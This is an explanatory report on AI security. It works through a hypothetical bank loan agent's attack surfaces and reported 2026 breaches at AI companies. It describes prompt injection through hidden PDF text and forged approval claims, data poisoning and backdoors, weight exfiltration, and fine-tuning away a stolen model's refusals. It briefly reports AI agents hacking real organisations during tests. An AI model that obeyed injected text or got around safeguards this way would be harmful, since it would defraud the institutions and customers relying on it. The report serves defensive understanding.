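# Security vulnerabilities of advanced AI systems: hacking, unauthorised access and the manipulation of automated decisions

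## The parts of an AI system and how attackers can reach them

AI security means protecting AI systems from people who want to steal them, read the data they hold, stop them working or manipulate what they do. Part of it is ordinary computer security, because models run on servers that need the same protection as any others. The rest deals with weaknesses in how models learn and process input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers only the weaknesses specific to machine learning. Attackers can use either kind of weakness and will usually choose whichever is easier to exploit.

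Lending illustrates these routes well because lenders have begun to hand decisions to software. *Allica Bank introduces fully-automated agentic AI loan decisions in minutes* (nocash.ro, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Allica, a British bank for small businesses, was testing a system on live applications that takes a loan request from an ordinary email and returns a decision within minutes, with no human involved. The bank says in the magazine Intelligent CXO that the software analyses the email, calls a "decisioning engine" and writes back if something is missing. Crosman (2026), in *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*, reports that TD, a Canadian-American bank, gives its first agent the narrower job of gathering missing documents and verifying data for mortgage applications. The lending platform Upstart says that more than 90% of its loans go through with no human intervention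 on its side.

Rules for AI in banking have lagged behind its use. Banks often let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos without updating their policies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) warned of new risks to retail customers in Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). Eleven months later, it published its expectations of firms and technology providers in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026).

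Suppose a bank builds a loan agent this way. It reads applications and their attachments, and is allowed to approve loans of up to £10,000 by itself. Larger loans go to a member of staff.

The central part of the system is a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. On its own it can only write. It becomes an AI agent when the bank connects it to tools, such as email, a credit bureau and the payment system, and lets it act in several steps. The definition in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) adds a condition that matters for security: humans check the agent much less often than it acts.

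*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent receives its instructions, may look something up in a database, may reason about the next step, and then writes a tool call, a structured request that makes other software act. The software's result goes into the model's context, which is all the text and images the model has before it when it produces its next output, and the loop starts again. For a loan, one turn might fetch a credit file, another might compare the stated salary with bank statements, and the last might release the money.

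### From training data to decision

A developer first trains the agent's model by running enormous amounts of text through it and adjusting billions of numbers inside it, called weights, so that its predictions improve. The bank may then train the model a little further on its own past applications. Anyone who can get material into either collection can attempt data poisoning, which means planting material in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues explain that some publishers of training datasets distribute lists of web addresses instead of the text itself, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and change what they serve. A fraud ring could also target the bank's own data by taking out and repaying many small loans in the name of staff at an invented employer, so that the next round of training teaches the model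 to trust that employer.

Poisoning can also leave a backdoor, behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. The trigger might be an odd phrase in the "purpose of loan" box. The model would treat every other applicant normally, so the bank's tests would look fine.

A trained model is a file of weights. Anyone who copies it can run and alter the model anywhere, which is why the research institute RAND grades the protection of weights from SL1 (against amateurs) to SL5 (against the most capable states). A thief who plans to attack the bank can also test attacks privately on the copy, and can use the weights to compute which wording will change the model's output instead of guessing. Vassilev and colleagues note that inputs found this way can work on other models too, so an attacker can use an openly published model to develop attacks on a closed one. An intruder who can change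 the file as well as read it can install a backdoor directly. A dishonest supplier can do the same before the bank downloads the model.

The model usually runs on a cloud company's machines, alongside login systems, databases and other people's software packages. Attackers can get in through routes also used against other computer systems, such as a stolen password, an unpatched server, a bribed administrator or a tampered update. They can then steal payslips and identity documents, or shut down lending and demand a ransom. In an attack specific to AI, they send inputs that make the model use far more computation than normal.

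The model receives each application together with the bank's standing instructions, known as the system prompt. These set the lending limits, the documents to require and the cases to pass to a person. An employee who can edit them can change lending policy with one sentence. If the bank also lets customers chat with the agent, a customer might get it to reveal its instructions and learn the exact income threshold. The customer might also try a jailbreak, a user's attempt to make a model break its own safety rules, perhaps to learn how to fake a payslip.

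The loan applicant supplies the documents, so the person with the most to gain writes much of what the model reads. If a PDF contains a line in white type on a white page telling the reader to approve the loan, the model reads it but a loan officer doesn't see it. This is prompt injection, text that a third party places in material a model reads to make the model serve that party instead of its user (here, the bank). David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes the same attack in a job applicant's CV, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes it in a grant proposal. Vassilev and colleagues also count some of the user's own attempts to manipulate the model as prompt injection, and call the third-party kind "indirect".

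The planted text can also come from someone other than the applicant, since the agent may look the business up online. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, gives its highest risk priority to attacks in which the system itself fetches the malicious text from an outside report or web page. The text can also make a claim instead of giving a command. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) use the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. The equivalent for a loan is a letter falsely stating that the branch manager has already cleared the file, which the agent may have no way to check.

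An attack causes loss when the agent acts on what it has read. For example, an attack in a PDF can lead the agent to call a tool with the wrong amount or account number. David C advises designers to judge the possible damage by imagining the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. Attackers can also reach the agent through its tools, because tool results return to the context. If they hacked a firm that supplies income checks, they could feed the agent false figures or new instructions for every applicant.

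The final step is the decision to approve, decline or refer. If a separate engine does the scoring, as at Allica, a hijacked model may be unable to overrule it. But the engine scores whatever figures the model extracted, so an attacker can still influence the decision by changing the salary it receives. The £10,000 ceiling limits the loss on each application, but an attacker with a hundred stolen identities can apply a hundred times and take £1 million. A patient applicant can also find out where refusals turn into approvals by varying one detail at a time.

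### What each attack damages

Security engineers classify harms by which of three properties they damage. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read something. Integrity means nobody has tampered with a system or made it serve the wrong purpose. Availability means the system works when people need it.

| Stage | Attack on the loan agent | Property lost |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Records that favour an invented employer; a backdoor | Integrity |
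| Training data | Enough junk to make the model useless | Availability |
| Weights | Copying the file | Confidentiality |
| Weights | Altering the file | Integrity |
| Hosting | Reading stored applications | Confidentiality |
| Hosting | Ransom or overload | Availability |
| Instructions | An insider's edit; a jailbreak | Integrity |
| Instructions | Coaxing out the lending rules | Confidentiality |
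| Documents | Hidden text or false approvals that win a loan | Integrity |
| Tool calls | A payment to the wrong account | Integrity |
| Tool calls | Emailing one customer's file to another person | Confidentiality |
| Decision | Repeated applications that reveal the thresholds | Confidentiality |

Jailbreaks fit this scheme badly because the person steering the model is its user. Vassilev and colleagues put them in a separate category, misuse. Of the 37 papers on prompt injection attacks that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 30 dealt with attacks on integrity, 4 with attacks on confidentiality and 2 with attacks on availability. The count reflects what researchers choose to study rather than what criminals do, but it fits the loan case, where most attackers would rather get a loan approved than obtain confidential information.

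### How this differs from ordinary software

Anyone who has defended a website would recognise much of the above, but not the way a language model takes in text. For years attackers used SQL injection, typing fragments of database commands into web forms, and careless websites ran them. Programmers prevent this by fixing the command first and passing the visitor's text separately, so that the database can never run that text as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection. The bank's instructions and the applicant's PDF arrive as one stream of tokens, the short chunks of text that models read and write, and the model predicts the next token from all of it.

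Developers put labels between the parts, but the labels are also text. Wang and colleagues explain that planted text can imitate trusted text and draw the model's attention away from the real instructions. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges, and sees a good chance that developers will never fix this problem as thoroughly as they fixed SQL injection.

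Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian doubt that a clean separation would be desirable. A loan agent has to let documents change what it does, because the bank wants it to act on a genuine letter from a guarantor. Ignoring such letters would block honest applicants, but accepting them would let forgeries through. They conclude that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. The argument is informal, and it depends on the agent having no way to verify a claim when it decides. A bank can often verify claims by phoning the guarantor or checking its own records, though each check reduces the speed that made the agent attractive.

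Language models are also harder to repair than conventional software. If a conventional lending program approves anyone whose surname contains an apostrophe, a programmer can find the faulty line, correct it and test the result. No line in a language model corresponds to "trust this employer". That behaviour is stored somewhere among billions of weights, along with everything else the model has learned, and engineers have no dependable way to remove it. They can retrain the model without the bad data, which is expensive and requires them to know which data was bad, or train it further on good examples, which may not work. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which backdoors survived both later fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) and additional safety training. They also point out that machine learning lacks the mathematical proofs that support much of modern cryptography,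 so developers adopt many defences because they seem to work. This makes the ordinary code around the model more valuable, because engineers can read, test and fix a rule such as a hard limit on daily payments.

### Who would attack, and why better models raise the stakes

NIST's taxonomy sorts attackers by whether they control the training data, the model or the outside material the model reads, or can only send it queries. A bank also needs to know who would have a motive to attack its system.

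Applicants control their own documents from the start and mostly want their loans approved. Some would paste in a line recommended on a forum without thinking of it as hacking. Criminals can apply in large numbers using stolen identities, and they can sell customer records even if no loan is approved. A competing lender might want the scoring method. A competitor of the applicant might want the loan refused, and could plant a damaging web page for the agent to find. Insiders at the bank, the developer or the cloud company already have access past most of the security controls. States have money and patience, and their interests include the weights of leading models, borrowers' private affairs and a means of disrupting another country's banks in a crisis.

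An AI agent could draft and submit applications for any of them, read the refusals and revise. Vassilev and colleagues describe set-ups that use this method, in which one model writes attacks, another receives them and a judge scores the results, with no human refining the wording. Researchers already use it to find weaknesses before release, but attackers could use it too.

A more capable model helps attackers and is also a better target. Its weights are worth more to a thief, and its owner tends to trust it with more. For example, an agent that only collected documents last year can approve loans this year. Syed and colleagues write that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, whereas an agent with access to a financial account may turn the same error into an action that is hard to undo. Longer memory also gives attackers another way in, because they can shape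 early exchanges to influence what the agent later accepts as normal.

Greater capability brings some protection, since newer models resist many crude injections. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant and found that fewer than 1% of fixed attacks succeeded, but 96.7% did once the attacks exploited the assistant's particular situation. As common tricks stop working, they expect attackers to turn to plausible claims about who sent or approved a request. Loan files contain many such claims.

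## Break-ins at AI companies through credentials, suppliers and insiders

An attacker who breaks into an AI company may be able to use a model the company has not released, or copy a model's weights and run them elsewhere without safeguards. Hiding text in a loan application, by contrast, only lets an attacker misuse the powers that the bank gave its AI agent.

### From a first foothold to the model

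Most break-ins start in systems far removed from the model. The intruder first needs a foothold, which can be any account or machine inside the company, however unimportant. They may get one through a fake login page, an unpatched server, a tampered software package or a sham job interview like those that preceded the October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Suppliers' staff often already have accounts on the company's systems, so an intruder can also start by breaking into a supplier.

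An intruder who has broken into a receptionist's laptop can reach very little from it, so they look for better credentials. These include passwords, the digital keys that programs use to log in to each other, and the session tokens that browsers store to keep users logged in. Engineers sometimes leave keys in source code or paste them into a chat. A stolen session token can let an intruder skip both the password and the code sent to the user's phone. Insiders and contractors don't need to steal credentials because they can use their own accounts, or lend them.

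Once inside, an intruder moves from system to system. They can learn who runs the computing cluster from the staff directory, find the new model's location in a chat channel, and get into the next machine with a key from somebody's notes. Defenders have a good chance of catching the intruder at this stage because some of this activity is unusual, such as a salesperson's account being used to read the cluster's documentation.

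At the end of this path, the intruder can use the model or copy it. Using it takes only an account and the right address, while copying it takes permission to read the weight files and a way to send out terabytes of data. According to RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, most work with a model doesn't require free access to its full weights, so a company can let many people use a model while letting very few read the weight files.

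### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company decided against a general release. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a few people in a private online forum gained access to the model the day it was announced.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays how the group reportedly gained access to the model. One member was a contractor for Anthropic who already had some access and provided the credentials. The group then guessed where the model was, helped by information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that works on AI training. Nothing in these accounts involves a new software flaw or broken encryption.

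The group used the model regularly and still had access when Bloomberg published its story on April 21. It reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. Neither outlet reported that anyone had copied the weights, though some headlines described the incident as a leak. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents it had seen. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments".

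Anthropic had offered the model to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could fix their own software first. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at those companies probably had access and that a leak was "bound to happen". A rough calculation supports him. If 5,000 people can use a model, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting in an outsider, the chance that at least one does is above 99%. Lindner also said that China must already have breached the model, but his only argument was that an online forum had done so.

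### Cathedral's agents in Anthropic's business software

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up that four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded a few months earlier, used AI agents to break into Anthropic's systems. Cathedral carried out the test under an Anthropic programme that authorises outsiders to look for flaws and report them.

*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that AI agents got into Anthropic's systems through other companies' software, which Anthropic used for administration, sales, HR and IT. By Cathedral's account, they reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages, some of which discussed Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of systems but said the agents never reached customers' conversations, Claude's responses, source code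 or model weights. The trade publication eSecurity Planet reported in October 2026 that Anthropic also acknowledged that some customers' contact and account details were exposed.

The 12-hour figure needs some care. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, then gave up and turned to a supplier's product. If so, Anthropic's own software held up better than the headlines suggested, but this is little comfort because a real attacker would also have moved on to the supplier.

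Anthropic says that its monitoring flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It is unclear how much the monitoring missed. Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and not disclosing all its testing, while Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Both companies have a commercial interest in their version of events. Cathedral, valued at $1.4 billion, sells security, and Anthropic's customers trust it with their data. Neither has named the suppliers or the flaws, so it is hard for outsiders to judge the dispute.

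An unnamed US official argued that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind. Reading a company's chat messages falls far short of copying its model weights, but messages about unreleased models could help a later intruder work out where to look, much as information from Mercor reportedly helped the Mythos group.

Other agents have broken into real organisations. According to Chowdhary, Anthropic said in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool against roughly 30 organisations, and disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had hacked real organisations in three incidents during its own tests. Also in July, AI agents under test entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly published models and datasets.

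### The recording device at OpenAI

Employees are a different problem because a company has to let them in. On September 30, 2026, an OpenAI team that sweeps offices for listening devices found one in a conference room where executives met. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that it was in a USB port on the back of a television, under toilet paper. On October 9, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi citizen, and the company fired him. He has pleaded not guilty to a single charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison.

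*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) sets out much of the FBI's account, which no court has yet tested. The FBI says that from September 24 Alfozan used his wife's chatbot account to ask about building a recorder and encrypting the audio. He also allegedly used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, calendars and the places where executives met. The room had no camera, but other cameras in the building showed him near it about half a dozen times in September, although he was not authorised to use it.

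OpenAI then installed a camera, which filmed him entering the room and looking behind the television on October 5. The FBI says that at about the same time he left a bag containing his wallet and a second recorder in another room. Forlini calls this visit a continued breakdown in security. OpenAI says that between September 30 and October 9 it put him on leave, suspended his network access and restricted where he could go, while agreeing the timing of his dismissal with the FBI. Whether the visit was a security failure depends on when those restrictions began and whether investigators wanted to see who came back for the device.

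The FBI says executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with government. As of mid-October, neither the FBI nor OpenAI had found evidence that any recording leaked. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

The main dispute is whether he was working for anyone. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors pointed to his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family. On October 19, Judge Alex Tse refused him bail as a flight risk. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* adds that he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for October 12 and that the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay his bond, whatever the amount. Prosecutors also say that the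 Saudi government paid for his wife and son's original tickets and that a Saudi military officer booked the flight they eventually took. The defence replies that the officer is his wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on The Wall Street Journal's coverage.

On November 24 the same judge released him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). In a motion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation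 was not over. The trial should begin in January 2027.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts to draw up the scale from SL1 to SL5, including 14 senior staff of leading AI companies and 6 government security specialists. They defined five kinds of attacker by the people, time and money each has available, and set a security level for each kind. A system at a given level can probably stop the corresponding kind of attacker and all weaker ones.

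| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
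| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The attacker's budget grows a hundredfold from SL2 to SL3 and again from SL4 to SL5. The same state can appear in either of the last two rows, depending on how badly it wants the model.

RAND also lists 38 attack vectors for getting at model weights, in nine groups. Several groups cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing the security system. Others cover less direct ways of getting at data or networks, entering buildings, tampering with suppliers' products, and recruiting or pressuring people. One group is specific to AI. A defender has to cover all of these, since an attacker blocked by strong encryption can bribe an administrator instead. The three cases of 2026 involved credentials, suppliers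 and an insider, and none, as reported, needed a technique specific to AI.

RAND's urgent recommendations start with a plan covering the full range of attackers. Companies should keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely watched systems, cut the number of people with access to the weights, and make them hard to extract through the interfaces that staff and customers use. They should also run programmes to detect insider threats, hire outside teams to imitate serious attackers, and add several layers of defence in case one fails. The hardest recommendation is confidential computing, in which the chip keeps the weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read.

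In 2024 RAND judged most of these measures feasible within about a year, and found that leading companies had not yet fully adopted them. Evidence on where companies stand now is thin. In May 2025 Anthropic announced new protections for its weights, which it said were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. That would be roughly SL3. The 2026 cases don't settle the question, because RAND's levels grade protection against theft of the weights, and no theft of weights has been reported in those cases. A company could protect its weights at SL4 and still fail to stop a contractor from sharing access to the model with friends.

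SL5 is easier to rule out. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states. In the first revision of an SL5 standard, from 2026, SL5 is still a goal for 2028 or 2029.

### How long it takes to copy a model

The size of a leading model gives defenders one advantage, because a large file takes time to copy out. A model with 2 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. An intruder with a connection of 1 gigabit per second, which many homes now have, could send it out in about 4.4 hours, so the theft could be finished overnight. If the company limits outgoing data to 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes about 18.5 days.

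That gives the defenders more than two weeks to notice an unusual, steady flow of data and cut it off. They don't need to know how the intruder got in, because the limit works equally well against a stolen password, a dishonest employee or an undiscovered software flaw. Anthropic said that its May 2025 protections included such limits. RAND recommends going further, with physical limits on bandwidth. An intruder with administrator rights may be able to switch off a software limit, but can't send more data through a cable than the hardware allows.

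The limit has to cover all routes out combined, because ten machines with a 10-megabit limit each can together send the file in under two days. Intruders can also shrink the file. Storing each weight in half a byte usually reduces a model's quality only a little, and it cuts the transfer time from 18.5 days to a little over 9. The delay only helps if someone is watching for intruders. The Mythos group used a restricted model until a journalist wrote about it, although using a model produces far less traffic than copying one.

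Serving customers also makes it harder to limit outgoing data, because a public service has to send them its answers. If it writes 100 billion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, it sends out 400 gigabytes of legitimate text daily. An intruder who could disguise weights as answers would need only five days' worth of that traffic to steal them. The company therefore has to place the tight limit on the machines that hold the weights and check that what leaves them is model output.

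Some thefts don't involve the network. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a shirt pocket, so guards and locked server cages still matter. Someone who only wants to use the model doesn't need to move the file. Research secrets are also much smaller than the weights. An hour of recorded speech can take up about 7 megabytes, which would pass through the 10-megabit limit in six seconds. RAND notes that an engineer can leave with a model's architecture, the design that the weights fit into, in their head. RAND concentrated on weights partly because it thought a company had a better chance of protecting them than of protecting its ideas.

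### Whether a company can keep a state out

An SL5 attacker has expertise years ahead of anything public, so defenders can't assume that the tools they rely on are sound. For example, on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. Logins and software updates depend on cryptography, so a weakness in it could let an intruder skip several of the steps described above.

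Pessimists argue that a company can't be this secure and still do its job. Customers expect to reach the model online at any hour, so the company can't disconnect it. Researchers run experiments on the weights every day, and RAND's proposals for the highest security level include completely isolated networks for training and research. Staff on such a network can't quickly install new software or look something up online from their work machines. A company that accepts these delays may lose its lead to one that doesn't. RAND doubted that companies would take the strictest measures without outside encouragement.

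Optimists answer that much of this burden comes from doing security badly or too late. Most researchers need to run a model and measure it, and a well-designed interface can let them do so without giving them the weights. RAND also suggests new hardware that would hold the weights and return only answers, much as banks already keep cryptographic keys in sealed devices. The SL5 standard similarly calls for bold departures from current practice but says they can be adapted to the way AI companies work. Its first revision deals mainly with things that take years, such as buildings, hardware orders and training an organisation, because a company can't add them quickly when it needs them. It also says that some requirements may need a government's help.

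The two sides are closer on dates than on costs. RAND said in 2024 that the necessary measures might take five years, which points to 2029. The standard is meant to keep SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, provided work starts now. Even on the optimistic view, companies will train and run several more generations of models before they can expect to keep out a determined superpower.

Whether strict security is worthwhile for an AI company depends heavily on how much it slows research, and nobody has published a good measurement of that. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and strict security slows its work by 10%. Over a year it loses about 1.2 months. If a theft would hand the rival the whole six months, the security is worth the delay if it lowers the chance of theft that year by at least 20 percentage points. The case for security is weaker if the company would lose less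 than its full lead, which is likely because a thief still needs chips and skilled staff. Harm to the public from a stolen model strengthens the case, but most of that harm would fall on people outside the company. If security slowed work by 50%, the company would give up all six months, and it would probably accept that only if a government required the same of its rivals.

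## What a breach exposes and what thieves can do with it

A break-in at an AI company or one of its customers can expose model weights, research methods, customers' conversations and files, the instructions that steer a product, and the keys to customers' other accounts. An intruder who can change this material is sometimes more dangerous than one who only copies it.

### Model weights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), points out that a thief who copies a model's weights can use the model immediately, without doing any research. Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. If each chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, 11 chips can hold the 2-terabyte model in the earlier example. Serving many users quickly would take more chips, but a criminal gang could rent enough for its own use.

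The developer can't see what a thief asks a stolen copy of a model to do, and has no account to suspend. Any safeguard that runs as a separate program, such as a filter that checks requests before they reach the model, stays on the developer's servers. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, Claude Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, and additional safeguards, particularly in cybersecurity and biology, let the company offer it more widely. Someone who stole that model's weights would not get any of those safeguards that run separately.

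A stolen model still refuses the requests its developers trained it to refuse, but the thief can weaken or remove those refusals by training it a little further on examples of it complying. *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk by Lahav and Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report on weights, gives the bypassing of safety measures as one reason to secure advanced models.

The thief can also test attacks on the copy in private, as in the loan example, so the developer never sees the failed attempts that might reveal an attacker. An exact copy is a much better guide to the original than a different model would be, at least until the developer retrains the original or changes the filters around it.

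### Free models that are only months behind

Stolen weights may be less worrying because some developers publish the weights of strong models for anyone to download, and users can remove those models' safeguards too, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Someone who wants a capable model without restrictions could therefore wait for an open one instead of stealing a closed one.

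The size of the gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't train on them, even by accident. For hacking ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of 6 to 7 months in October 2026, and Semafor reports an estimate of 4 to 7 months from Britain's AI Security Institute.

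Several months is a long time in hacking. The companies that got Claude Mythos Preview early had a head start on repairing their software, but a thief with the weights could have started looking for the same flaws on the same day. If a thief copies a model three months before its release, and open models catch up six or seven months after the release, the thief has nine or ten months with a model that no open model can match.

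So the argument holds for an ordinary fraudster, who can do plenty with a free model, and for thefts of older models. It is weak for a state that wants a new hacking tool before its targets have patched their systems. It doesn't apply to a company's other secrets, such as customer files, because they have no open equivalent.

### Research methods

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new way to clean training data or a method that lets a finished model answer with less computation. They cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 such advances halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls to roughly a third each year, so a rival that stole a year's progress could spend $100 million training a model that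 would otherwise have cost it nearly $300 million.

Stolen weights give the thief one model, which will become outdated, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief later trains. The thief can only use the method this way with the chips, data and engineers needed to train models. A gang that could easily run a stolen model but couldn't train one would have little use for a training method, except to sell it.

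Ideas are harder to guard than files because they can be very small and many people need them for their work. A company can ban weights from laptops, but its methods are in code, design documents, slides, chat messages and researchers' heads. Experts at RAND's workshop said that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, which most of today's language models rely on, could leak through an overheard phone call.

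The report lists 44 attack vectors, most of them taken from RAND's work on model weights. Six are new: former employees, coaxing secrets out of staff in conversation, looking over someone's shoulder, surveillance from outside, surveillance from inside, and poisoning training data so that a model later reveals secrets. The 20 experts worried most about people, including employees who accidentally reveal secrets at a conference. Companies' own AI tools are also a growing concern, because a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may show one team's secret work to another.

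RAND's five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) correspond to the same five classes of attacker as its security levels for model weights. Their main principle is compartmentalisation, dividing research so that as few people as possible know all of it.

| Level | Examples of what it adds | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intruders on important machines | Very little |
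| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers | Little |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments; no personal devices for AI research; monitoring for unusual staff behaviour | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments; shielded rooms; strict rules on foreign travel | Changes how the company operates |
| ISL5 | Isolated sites; no remote work on protected methods; nobody in more than one top compartment | Security comes before keeping systems running |

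These levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed about the expensive ones. Some conventional cybersecurity experts doubted that soundproofed and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most intelligence experts thought them essential for defending against states. Strictly limiting which parts of the work each researcher can see may also slow the research, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

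### Conversations and access tokens

People ask chatbots about illnesses, lawsuits and unannounced mergers, and often upload related documents. Thieves can use this material for blackmail, insider trading or writing convincing fake emails.

In January 2025 researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open to the internet with no password. Fortune (2025) reports that they found it "within minutes" of starting to look. The database held more than a million log entries, dating from January 6, including chats in plain text and secret keys. Anyone who found it could also take full control of it. Wiz says that it avoided intrusive searches and that DeepSeek promptly secured the database. One conversation can produce many log entries, so the number of people affected may be far below a million. Wiz's account contains no evidence that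 criminals took the data, but they could have found it as easily as Wiz did.

A product connected to other accounts also holds digital keys to them, called access tokens. Drift, a chatbot that Salesloft supplied to many corporate websites, held tokens for its customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' sales and support records. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* reports that intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025, and stole the tokens.

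*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025), Google's report on the attack, describes how thieves exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from August 8 until at least August 18. They then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys that might get them into other systems. The data included support cases, where customers sometimes paste such credentials. On August 9 the thieves also got into the email of a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

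Google's analysts knew of more than 700 organisations the theft might have affected, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. They said a single token stolen from Salesloft had given the thieves access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. The thieves didn't need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce's software, and nothing in Google's account suggests they had to trick the Drift chatbot.

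In its first notice, on August 20, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift but did not mention the token theft (Krebs on Security, 2025). Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens that day, but the thieves already had the data, including any passwords in it. A loan agent's tokens would be more dangerous because they might also let thieves make payments.

### Instructions that an intruder can rewrite

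An intruder who can change a product's system prompt can do much more harm than one who only reads it. The risk got wide attention in March 2026 because of Lilli, an AI platform that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff.

CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the security start-up's AI agent found an old-fashioned SQL injection flaw in the platform, Lilli, on February 28 and could read and write the entire production database within two hours. CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts and 95 sets of instructions and model settings. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms that there was a vulnerability and that the firm fixed it within hours. It adds that an investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party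 had accessed client data. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the files themselves were in separate storage and "never at risk" (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*).

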